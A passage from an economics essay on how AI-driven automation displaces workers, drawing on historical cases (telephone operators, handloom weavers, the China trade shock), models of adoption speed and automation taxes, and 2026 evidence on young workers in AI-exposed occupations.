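In the modest scenario, cognitive occupations employ 62% of workers and shrink by 0.5%, so about 3 in every 1,000 workers have to leave them. If each loses 1.4 years' pay, the total loss is a little over 4 years' pay. Total labor income is 0.6% higher than without AI, which gives the same 1,000 workers 6 extra years' pay between them every year. Workers as a group would make up the loss in less than a year, but the three who had to leave would bear all of it. This estimate is rough. The number of displaced workers could be smaller, because some occupations can shrink through retirement, or larger, because people also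 lose jobs in occupations that aren't shrinking overall.

### How much of the loss is due to technology

The studies so far combine layoffs from every cause. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the decline in earnings after job loss to technological change. Whatever the reason for a layoff, new technology made it harder to find an equally good job afterward. The 45% is not the share of layoffs that technology caused.

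*Technological change and the consequences of job loss* measures technological change in each occupation by the increase in the share of its online job ads that ask for computer or software skills. The paper matches this measure to a national survey of displaced workers. A short summary with the same title reports that displaced workers from the occupations that changed fastest between 2007 and 2017 lost the most, and that those who switched occupations account for this result.

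An office administrator whose employer goes bankrupt may find that other employers now ask for database skills the old job never required. Without those skills, the administrator becomes a receptionist and earns less. Technology had made the administrator's skills outdated years earlier, but the administrator's pay didn't fall until the layoff. If AI works the same way, some of its cost will stay hidden while the economy is growing and few people lose their jobs.

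*Essays on Macroeconomics and Labor Economics* (Braxton, 2020), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the work, attributed about 50% of the losses to technological change. Braxton got this figure by removing technological change from a model of the labor market and seeing how much smaller the losses became. The other half came from the loss of skills specific to an occupation. Braxton also distinguishes this kind of technological change from automation, because the software makes workers more productive if they know how to use it. The exact percentage depends on measuring technological change by computer requirements in job ads, which are only one sign of it.

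The finding weakens the common reassurance that AI will do little harm if it assists people instead of replacing them. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) linked patents to records of individual workers and reached a similar result. Labor-saving technologies predicted lower earnings for all the workers they affected. Technologies that make labor more productive raised employment and total wages in an occupation, but predicted losses for its older and highly paid workers. An occupation can therefore grow while many of its existing workers lose, because newcomers with newer skills take the additional jobs.

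### The telephone operators

The automation of telephone exchanges is a rare case where researchers can follow both the workers who lost an occupation and the young people who would otherwise have entered it. In 1920, switchboard operators connected almost every American call by hand. The job was one of the most common for women, and AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Over the next twenty years, exchanges serving more than half of the network switched to mechanical equipment that let callers dial numbers themselves.

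Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could measure the effects because cities switched to dial service at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in 1939. They used archives and newspapers to date the change in the 332 cities, out of almost 3,000 in their sample, that had begun to switch by 1940. They used public family trees to link census records even when the women changed their names at marriage. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and both groups with similar working women from the same neighborhoods.

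When a city automated its telephone exchanges, the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80%. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the change were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would have been without it, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working. Women who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and on average their occupations paid 5 to 6% less than those of comparable operators elsewhere. Few found other work at the telephone company or at another firm's switchboard.

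These effects are moderate, partly because most operators were young and many would have left paid work within ten years anyway. The pay figure is based on typical earnings in each occupation, so it misses losses within an occupation. In a government survey from the time, 51 of 78 displaced operators in two cities had jobs a year later, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

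The next generation fared very differently. Telephone operating had provided about 2% of jobs for American-born white women aged 16 to 25. Because turnover was high, automation may have closed off a first job for as many as 10 to 15% of the largest age groups. Yet their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists and secretaries at similar wages or took restaurant jobs at lower wages. Feigenbaum and Gross found no significant drop in young women's wages overall, though the wage data are limited.

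Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory of new tasks predicts. Dial telephones did little for productivity, so the new jobs probably didn't come from cheaper calls making everyone richer. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places that the Great Depression hit hard, so it depended on other employers being ready to hire.

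The case is an encouraging precedent for AI because local economies adjusted within about a decade, even though machines removed most of an occupation almost overnight, more abruptly than is likely for most jobs today. But the precedent is limited because the occupation was a small part of total employment, and the same machine did not threaten the typing jobs that replaced it.

### Places that recover without their workers

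The best evidence on how displacement affects places comes from trade with China. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American areas that made goods China was starting to export with areas that made other things. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to Chinese imports. Wages and employment also fell in the exposed areas relative to the others, although textbook models predicted that people would soon move to better jobs elsewhere. In a 2021 follow-up, they reported that the surge in imports had leveled off around 2010, but the exposed areas still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019.

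*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses government records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019 to separate the effects on places from the effects on people. After 2010, the places exposed to import competition gained more jobs than they had lost, but former manufacturing workers took very few of the new jobs outside manufacturing. Almost all of those jobs went to young adults and immigrants taking their first jobs in the United States. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, reports that most of the growth was among Hispanic workers and workers in a category for other groups, while employment of US-born Black and white workers declined.

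Most of the former manufacturing workers stayed in the labor market, but they never fully made up their lost earnings. Autor and colleagues describe them as aging in place while the community changed around them. Few left for better labor markets, and *Places versus People* reports that the trade shock reduced migration both into and out of the exposed areas through 2019. The paper also reviews research showing that in Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom, earnings grew more slowly for workers in import-competing industries than for comparable workers.

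The number of jobs in a place can recover while the share of adults with a job stays low, so job counts alone can hide lasting damage. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 6,000 have jobs until a factory closes and 600 of them lose theirs. Fifteen years later the town has 11,200 adults and 6,200 jobs, more than at the start, but the share of adults with a job has fallen from 60% to about 55%. Autor and colleagues found this pattern in the exposed areas, where employment rebounded but stayed low relative to population.

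Displacement had different causes for the telephone operators and the manufacturing workers, but in both cases much of the adjustment happened when new people entered the labor market and took different jobs. The existing workers adjusted much less.

### What carries over from trade to AI

This pattern probably carries over from import competition to AI, because it comes more from workers' circumstances than from what eliminated the job. A 50-year-old has fewer years to earn back the cost of retraining and has experience that may be worth little to a new employer. Workers that age also often own a house, which can make it harder to move for work.

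AI may devastate fewer towns than Chinese imports did. Factories that make the same goods tend to cluster, so imports could take away a large part of one town's income while leaving the next town untouched. The shops and restaurants where factory workers spent their wages lost business too. Office work is spread more evenly, and a city that loses bookkeeping jobs usually has many other employers. The exceptions would be places where a call center or an insurer's back office dominates the local economy. Job losses from AI may also be harder to notice, because the same number would be a small share of the jobs in every city instead of a large share in a few.

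Trade also hit particular industries, whereas AI affects tasks that occur in many industries. When a furniture factory closed, its accountant could do the same work for a hospital. If software takes over accounting tasks, the factory and the hospital both need fewer accountants. The Pennsylvania data suggest that finding similar work matters a lot: displaced manufacturing workers lost 17 to 19% of their earnings in the fifth year if they found another manufacturing job, but 38% if they had to leave the sector. The small losses in finance are reassuring only if other financial firms are still hiring. An office worker displaced by AI could have more trouble than those workers did finding a job that uses the same skills.

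Education could make the transition easier. The people most exposed to Chinese imports were manufacturing workers, few of whom had degrees, while AI mostly affects cognitive occupations, which employ more graduates. Graduates tend to have more savings and move more readily, and some can learn to work with the technology, but they also have higher salaries to lose. Kogan and colleagues found that highly paid workers lose even from technologies that help their occupation, so education may not protect them.

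AI could affect far more people than imports did because most American workers are in cognitive occupations, though it would not displace most of them. If many occupations need fewer people at once, displaced workers will compete with each other for the remaining openings. Slower adoption would ease this competition, but it would not restore the value of skills that employers no longer need.

### The Engels' pause

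During the Industrial Revolution, slow wage growth seems to have affected Britain as a whole. The economic historian Robert Allen called the episode "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) divides British growth into two stages. In the first half of the 19th century, real wages stagnated while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. After the middle of the century, wages grew in line with productivity.

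Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause* (2019) quotes Allen's main figures. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46%, but real wages only 12%. If both figures used the same prices, labor's share of income would have fallen by 23% (1.12 ÷ 1.46 = 0.77), for example from 60% to 46%.

Allen's explanation resembles the previous section's argument about scarce capital. New machines increased the need for capital, so its owners earned more. As *Engels' pause* describes, they saved and invested part of their growing income, and wages caught up once enough capital had accumulated. Earlier economists had other theories. David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus thought any rise in wages would lead to more births and push wages down again, while Karl Marx thought technology inherently saved labor.

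Other historians dispute the size and cause of the pause. Allen's comparison uses Charles Feinstein's wage index, and a rival series by Gregory Clark shows faster growth. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labor's share of income changed little.

Both can be true because there are two ways to adjust wages for inflation. Suppose money wages rise by 40%. The prices of what the country produces stay the same on average, but the things workers buy, such as food, become 25% more expensive. Relative to the prices of what employers sell, wages have risen by 40%, so labor's share hardly changes if output per worker has grown by a similar amount. Relative to the prices of what workers buy, wages have risen by only 12% (1.40 ÷ 1.25 = 1.12). These numbers are invented,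 but Crafts finds the same pattern in the data. He concludes that this period is not a historical case of rapid labor-saving technology severely reducing labor's share.

The cause of the pause made little difference to workers at the time, whose standard of living rose slowly either way, but it matters a great deal for predicting AI's effects. Allen attributes the pause to the technology and the scarcity of capital, and if he is right, AI could produce another one. Crafts attributes it largely to the cost of living and to productivity growth that was modest to begin with, which would make it much weaker evidence of how automation affects labor's share. The dispute is still open, and the British national figures alone are weak evidence for a new Engels' pause.

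### The handloom weavers

The evidence is clearer for cotton weavers. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) explains that mechanical spinning at first benefited home weavers by making yarn cheaper. Then the power loom automated weaving too. One power loom could produce more cloth than 10 to 20 handweavers, according to The Wire's *What Happens to the Weavers*, and it created relatively few factory jobs. Average pay for handloom cotton workers fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 by 1820. In two Lancashire towns, weaving families' earnings halved in the five years from 1814.

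Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, but Acemoglu and Johnson report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. They think this probably changed Ricardo's mind about machines, which he had at first expected to help workers.

In the task model, spinning machines complemented weaving, and power looms later replaced it. Current AI could follow the same course in some occupations. A translator who works faster with AI may earn more while customers still want a person to check the text, and less once they don't. Rising pay in an occupation that uses AI is good for its workers now, but it doesn't show that the next version of AI won't replace them.

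### Whether "short run" is the right name

Economists' definition of the short run can include an adjustment that takes sixty years, though in ordinary English the phrase suggests a year or two. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 was 54 in 1840, and had spent most of a working life in the period before wages caught up.

*Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) divides four centuries of British and American history into four phases. Output per worker grew in all of them, but the average real wage was flat in two, Britain's early industrialization (1770 to 1840) and the period after 1970. Some commentators expect AI to bring a milder version of this. *The pause before the gale*, an optimistic commentary from Faster, Please! in early 2026, describes "an Engels' Pause in a minor key," in which productivity rises while many workers' wages lag, but treats it as a transition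 to much better times.

The value of the transition depends on how long it lasts and who receives the eventual gains. At the 5% discount rate that Davis and von Wachter use, a dollar gained in 60 years is worth about 5 cents today, and it will rarely go to the person who bore the loss. In the towns that competed with Chinese imports, the number of jobs recovered within about a decade, but the former factory workers were still behind in 2019, and many will not catch up before they retire.

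## Why the speed of adoption changes the cost

The handloom weavers waited decades for better wages, but a faster transition would not necessarily have been better for them. Power looms would have arrived sooner, and more weavers would have needed other work at the same time. Economists can separate the effect of speed from the effect of automation itself by holding the final amount of automation fixed and varying only its speed.

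*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) examines how the speed of AI adoption changes the cost of the transition. The results depend on adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers an economy can retrain and place in new work in a year. Governments and firms can raise this capacity by adding instructors, courses and advisers, but doing so takes time.

### A queue for new work

In the model, AI spreads along an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again as the last firms follow. If *a* is the fraction of eventual adoption reached so far and κ is a number that sets the speed, then

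yearly increase in *a* = κ × *a* × (1 − *a*).

In Levy Yeyati's model, machines eventually take over 35% of all work, and a tenth of that shift has already happened at the start. The share of the workforce displaced each year is 35% × κ × *a* × (1 − *a*), where κ is the speed of adoption and *a* is the fraction of the shift completed so far. Displacement peaks at 35% × κ ÷ 4, when *a* is one half. Levy Yeyati mainly compares κ = 0.3 with κ = 1.

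| | Slower path (κ = 0.3) | Faster path (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Time until displacement peaks | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Peak displacement, share of workforce per year | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Total displacement still to come | 31.5% | 31.5% |

Even the slower path is fast for the normal-technology scenario. If adoption took 30 years, the same formula would give a peak of 1.3%.

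Displaced workers join a queue for retraining and new jobs. Without congestion, they would spend about nine and a half months in it on average, an estimate based on records from the main federal retraining program. As the queue grows, the number of people who get through each year approaches a ceiling, the adjustment capacity *Z*:

completions per year = *Z* × (1 − e^(−1.26 × queue ÷ *Z*)).

Levy Yeyati's main case sets *Z* at 2.625% of the workforce per year, equal to peak displacement on the slower path. If 1% of the workforce is in the queue, people get through at a rate of 1% per year, so the typical wait is about a year. If 10% is in the queue, the rate is only 2.6%, and the wait grows to almost four years.

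Workers in the queue sometimes also get a chance to leave the labor force with other support, such as disability insurance or early retirement, and they take it if it is worth more to them than waiting. Fast adoption lengthens the wait, which makes staying less attractive. It also means many people finish retraining at about the same time, which pushes down wages in the occupations that hire them.

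Levy Yeyati calibrated this decision so that, on the slower path, 8% of displaced workers leave the labor force. The 8% figure comes from a January 2024 survey of displaced Americans, in which the rate was about 4% for people under 35 and 18% for those aged 55 to 67. The estimate of how strongly people respond when waiting becomes more or less worthwhile comes from research on extended unemployment benefits.

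On the faster path, 26% of displaced workers leave. Exits rise from about 2.5% to 8.2% of the whole workforce, although machines take over the same amount of work.

### What the faster path has to earn

Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that for these gains to offset the additional losses in market output, AI would have to raise labor productivity by 12.0% once adoption is complete. This is a one-time rise, not a yearly growth rate. About 8.1 points of it would make up for people who leave the labor force, and 3.8 points for time spent in the queue.

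The threshold for welfare is lower, at 7.2%, because people who stop working gain time for their families, their homes or rest. Levy Yeyati values this time at 58% of the lost earnings, based on an experiment with job applicants. The remaining 42% of the 8.1 points is a loss of 3.4 points, and the time in the queue adds the other 3.8.

Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of AI's productivity gain. One is 1.4%, based on the hours that workers report, and the other two are the OECD's lower and upper cases, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the OECD's upper case would justify the faster path on welfare grounds, and none of the three would justify it on market output. But the OECD estimates date from 2024, and AI has improved so much since then that the true gain could be larger.

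Faster adoption does much less harm when the economy has more capacity to adjust. Doubling that capacity lowers the welfare threshold from 7.2% to 3.4%, and halving it raises the threshold to 9.0%. But with only a sixth of the capacity, the threshold is 7.6%, because so many people give up even when adoption is slow that speeding it up adds fewer exits. A lower threshold can therefore mean either that an economy copes well with displacement or that it copes badly at any speed.

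### Why employers do not wait

Each displaced worker who joins the queue slows it down for everyone else. Levy Yeyati estimates that one more displacement at the peak of the slower path costs society 2.51 years of average earnings in present value. The displaced worker's own transition accounts for 1.22 years. The other 1.29 years are an externality on other people in the queue, who wait longer or give up. For a displacement five years after the peak, the total falls to 1.22 years and the externality to 0.46, partly because later losses count for less in present value.

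Suppose average earnings are $60,000. If an employer waits five years to automate one job, it spares workers about $77,000 in losses. But if automating now instead of later earns the employer an extra $40,000, it will automate now, because it doesn't bear the workers' losses. Even a law that made it compensate its own displaced worker in full would not change the decision, because waiting would save it only about $28,000 in compensation. The other $50,000 or so in losses would fall on people who never worked there.

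### How much the model can show

The thresholds deserve little weight, because nobody has measured adjustment capacity. Levy Yeyati treats it as a scenario and assumes rather than estimates how the queue slows down. The figure of 2.625% of the American workforce is about 4.5 million people a year, whereas the federal program trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 program year. But employers used to lay off about 9 million workers a quarter, by Davis and von Wachter's count, and many of those workers found similar work without a program. The relevant capacity depends on how many people need a new occupation, not just a new employer.

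The amount of automation matters as much as the speed. If machines eventually take over 25% of work instead of 35%, the welfare threshold falls to 3.8%, and at 45% it rises to 9.9%. In the model, automation doesn't directly raise demand for labor in the occupations that absorb displaced workers. This omits part of the productivity effect, so fast adoption may look worse than it is. But the model also gives no extra weight to losses that fall on a few people and excludes the value of experience useful only in the old job, which could make fast adoption look better than it is.

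The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because the direction depends only on the possibility that displacement grows faster than the economy's ability to move people into new work. If that ability grows by 5% a year, the welfare threshold still falls only to 6.5%.

### When workers cannot borrow

Automation can also come too fast even without congestion. Suppose an accounts clerk's income falls from $50,000 to $35,000 for three years and then recovers in a new occupation. The clerk would like to borrow against the later income, but banks rarely lend against income from a job the borrower doesn't have yet. An extra $1,000 now is therefore worth much more to the clerk than $1,000 in three years.

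A firm deciding whether to automate uses the market interest rate to compare present and future profits. It ignores that automating lowers clerks' income when they need it most. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) proves that firms will then automate too much. In the paper's basic model, an automation tax combined with measures that affect how workers change occupations can make displaced workers better off and leave everyone else as well off as before. The argument does not require a preference for equality.

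Beraja and Zorzi also built a more realistic version of their model and matched it to American wages by occupation since 1980. The best policy in that version slows automation so that it takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. The tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

Delay produces a small overall gain, equivalent to 0.20% of consumption, but some people lose. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, while workers in other occupations lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. An earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put the overall gain at 4%, which suggests that the size of the benefit depends heavily on details of the model. The case for some delay is therefore stronger than the case for any particular estimate of its benefit.

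### Slower use or slower invention

A tax on automation and slower progress in AI would both delay displacement, but their costs differ. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies the automation of routine jobs in the United States after 1985. Only 2.7% of workers left these jobs each year, so half would still have been in them after 25 years. Their incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000, relative to what they would otherwise have been, and in the model they recover by 2025.

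Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a tax of 7.5 to 10% on automation from 1985 to 1995, then phased out gradually, would have eliminated these workers' welfare loss. But they find no benefit from slowing technological progress itself, even without a tax.

A small tax mainly stops automation that was barely worthwhile. A 5% tax deters an insurer from buying software that costs 2% less than its clerks, but not software that costs half as much as they do. The economy therefore loses very little, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower progress, by contrast, would make both kinds of software worse or more expensive, so the economy would also lose part of the large savings. On this evidence, the displacement of workers is a much stronger reason to discourage some uses of AI for a while than to hold back research.

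Slow adjustment by workers reduces the benefits of a technology. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) uses census data on men to compare two periods. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for machinists and toolmakers. Employment in such occupations grew quickly, and both younger and older workers moved into them. After 1980, computers and communications technology raised demand in other occupations, including scientists and managers. Pay in those occupations rose first, employment grew only after 2000, and all of the growth came from younger workers.

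Adão and colleagues attribute much of the difference to skills. The growing factory occupations involved tasks similar to those other workers already did, but the computer-intensive occupations did not. In their model, the welfare loss from a slow transition would be a third smaller if existing workers could change occupations much more easily.

It isn't yet clear which of these periods AI will resemble. Many office workers can learn to use a chatbot, because it takes instructions in plain English, but a bookkeeper who has to become a nurse or an electrician needs years of training. When retraining takes that long, much of the adjustment has to come from retirement and from young people choosing other careers, as it did with telephone operators. If careers last 45 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, an occupation that stops hiring loses about a third of its workers to retirement in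 14.6 years, but only a tenth in 4.4 years.

### Whether to tax automation

Other economists support an automation tax because of its effect on inequality. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles argued in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that the tax should be positive during the transition and fall to zero once the affected generations have retired. Young people can still choose another occupation, so they need less protection.

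In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2023) make a case for taxing robots that does not depend on the transition being temporary. An income tax cannot distinguish between people who earn little because a machine has lowered their pay and people who choose to work less. A tax on robots raises pay in the jobs where robots compete with workers, without rewarding anyone for working fewer hours. But they also show that the best tax on robots may become smaller as automation deepens, even while inequality increases.

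Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) would prefer to correct the balance between taxes on labor and capital directly. They find that if this is not possible, an automation tax can raise efficiency, because the last tasks that firms automate save little money but still displace workers ("so-so automation").

The most obvious objection to a tax is that it sacrifices some of the gains. The technology think tank ITIF (2020) argued that a proposal from MIT's Work of the Future project to raise the effective tax rate on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. Caselli and Manning's theorem partly supports this worry, because it requires that machines not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and a permanent tax on all machinery would work against that condition. A small, temporary tax on automation alone is easier to defend.

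*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, a 2026 preprint, uses a model of the American economy and finds that the best robot tax is zero in its main case. However, it compares economies that have finished adjusting, so it does not contradict Beraja and Zorzi or Lehr and Restrepo, whose taxes also phase out in the long run.

A tax may also fall on technology that helps workers rather than replacing them. A tax office can identify a self-service checkout, and the Swiss canton of Geneva considered taxing those. AI software is much harder to classify, because a hospital can use the same language model to replace a typist or to help a nurse. Lehr and Restrepo's results apply only to technology that substitutes for workers. They also acknowledge that helping the affected workers directly would be better if governments could identify them, because it wouldn't disturb production. But direct help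 can be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a wage supplement would have to pay the average affected worker about $20,000, in present value, to match the benefit of their tax.

Foreign competition limits how far one country can slow automation. Neither Beraja and Zorzi's model nor Levy Yeyati's includes foreign rivals that automate while domestic firms wait. If a country taxes AI translation, its customers can buy translations from abroad, and its translators may lose their work anyway. Foreign competition matters less for hospitals, schools and shops, which mostly compete with others in the same country. A government can also avoid the problem by expanding adjustment capacity rather than slowing adoption, if retraining works well enough.

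### Gradual adoption, sudden layoffs

Layoffs may come in bursts even if AI spreads slowly. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical and assembly-line work, disappeared mostly during recessions and did not return in the recoveries.

The bank Goldman Sachs reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's economist Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs stayed stable in good times and fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an additional 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

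This has two plausible explanations. Reorganizing an office disrupts its work, and the disruption costs less when there are few customers. Also, a job that barely pays for itself can survive for years while business is good, and then a small fall in sales can end it.

Critics question how much of the pattern is due to technology. Foote and Ryan (2015), in *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, assembled employment data by occupation back to 1947 and found that routine manual jobs had always fallen sharply in recessions, even long before computers. Many of these jobs are in manufacturing and construction, which shrink in every downturn. Sales and clerical jobs did become more sensitive to recessions over time, but so did high-skill jobs, which technology had favored.

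International evidence also counts against the idea that modern technology causes jobless recoveries. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is modern technology responsible for jobless recoveries?*, examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions, even in industries that used many routine tasks or were more exposed to robots. The 2016 working paper of the same title limits this conclusion to developed countries outside the United States.

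For the United States, Gaggl and Kaufmann (2019), in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, support the original finding. They sorted occupations statistically into two groups by how employment moved over the business cycle, and the groups roughly matched routine and non-routine work. Employment in both groups began to behave differently around 1990. Without that change, employment would have recovered better after the three recessions that followed. The timing is consistent with computers causing the change, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as trade.

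Graetz and Michaels test whether technology slows the recovery of employment, while Goldman's claim is mainly about when job losses happen. Losses could cluster in recessions even if other industries soon hired as many people as had lost their jobs. The American evidence for clustering is fairly good, but AI may cause less of it, because AI mostly affects office work, and office jobs have usually fallen less in recessions than factory and construction jobs.

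Foote and Ryan's data do support another part of Levy Yeyati's argument. Unemployed middle-skill workers without college degrees rarely moved into high- or low-skill jobs. Those who didn't return to middle-skill work often stopped looking for work, though some started again a month later.

Timing could greatly affect how many people need help at once. Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the transition if it eventually raises productivity by 15%, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. In August 2025, Goldman had estimated displacement at 6 to 7%, within a range of 3 to 14%. The estimate is uncertain, and it rose without any change in the assumed productivity gain.

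In June 2026, Briggs described the 9% as about 15 million workers over a decade. Spread evenly, that is 0.9% of the workforce a year, far below the adjustment capacity in Levy Yeyati's main case. But if two thirds of the displacement happened in two years of recession, the rate would be 3% a year, above that capacity. These workers would also be looking for jobs when few employers were hiring. In Davis and von Wachter's data, men who lost their jobs in such conditions lost twice as much in earnings as those who lost them in good times.

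## What AI has done to jobs by late 2026

American employers were laying off very few people in the autumn of 2026. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they laid off 1.6 million workers in September, or 1% of everyone on their payrolls. New claims for unemployment insurance averaged 195,000 a week over the four weeks to November 7, the lowest average on record. But employers were also hiring slowly, taking on 5.4 million people in September, a rate of 3.4%. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market. Productivity figures don't show an obvious AI boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years.

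These figures rule out mass displacement, but they could easily fail to show a smaller effect. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030, which is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the official rate. Researchers therefore compare workers whom AI affects a lot with those it affects less.

### What the data can show

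An occupation is exposed if current AI can perform or speed up many of its tasks. To measure exposure, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, rate how much language models could perform or speed up each task in a US government catalog of occupations. Anthropic instead publishes statistics on the tasks people use its model Claude for. Neither measure shows whether a particular employer uses AI, so an accountant whose firm bans chatbots counts as just as exposed as one who uses them all day.

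To measure AI's effect on jobs, researchers usually rank occupations by their exposure to AI and compare how employment has changed in each group. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes this research as inconclusive so far. One difficulty is that the more exposed occupations also involve more office work, employ more graduates and are easier to do from home, so anything else that hurt office workers after 2022 can look like an effect of AI.

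Several things other than AI could explain weaker hiring of beginners. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work may have made employers less willing to take on beginners, and students who spent part of the pandemic out of the classroom may have learned less.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

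*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. The first results appeared in August 2025 and a thorough revision a year later.

The data show no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

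Young workers are the exception. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

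Total employment can be healthy despite a 19% gap for one group because the group is small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. The group's shortfall from its earlier path is therefore at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (10% × 57% × 21%).

The effect of AI on employment seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic's statistics distinguish conversations in which Claude does a task for someone from those in which it helps the person do it. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each additional standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of use in which Claude does the task. Use in which Claude helps had no such association with young workers' employment, and was associated with gains of about 2% for workers aged 41 to 49. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that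 AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what beginners have, and complements knowledge gained from practice.

Base pay has hardly diverged between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employers may be slow to change salaries, or they may have adjusted bonuses and stock awards, which the data don't include.

Women are more exposed to AI than men on average. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, finds that men's employment grew faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, largely because of workers without a bachelor's degree.

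### How jobs can disappear without layoffs

The employment gap between young workers in high- and low-exposure occupations comes from differences in hiring, not from more people leaving. In the ADP data, workers at every age and level of AI exposure have become less likely to leave their employers since 2022. The drop was at least as large for young workers in highly exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed ones.

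Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers. Each year 30% of them quit, move up or turn 26, and employers hire 300 to replace them. If employers now hire only 240 a year, employment falls to 940 after one year and about 870 after three. It eventually settles at 800, a fifth below where it started, without any layoffs, because at that size 240 workers leave each year and 240 join.

Layoff figures don't include people whom employers would otherwise have hired. Most of these people don't appear in unemployment claims either, because the insurance generally covers only people who have recently worked. A law graduate who settles for waiting tables counts as employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't show the loss. The studies of displaced workers described earlier also leave these people out, because they follow only people who had held a job for years.

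There is some direct evidence of harm to new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment among the most AI-exposed new graduates was initially down by 5 percentage points, and their earnings were down by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

On the other hand, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate, which includes those who had stopped looking but still wanted a job, was nearly two percentage points higher but didn't rise significantly either.

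Both results could be right. Unemployment can stay flat if graduates accept worse jobs, and averaging across all graduates dilutes an effect on the most exposed majors. Young people may also recover more easily than displaced workers, because they have no seniority to lose and can still choose another occupation. Most of the young women who would once have become telephone operators did choose another occupation. But we don't know whether today's graduates will catch up, since the first to be affected have been working for only a few years.

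### Rival explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They tested several other causes by comparing occupations that are similar in other respects, such as sensitivity to interest rates. The table shows how much employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms in the sample since 2018. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

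| What the comparison holds constant | Relative change, November 2022 to June 2026 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
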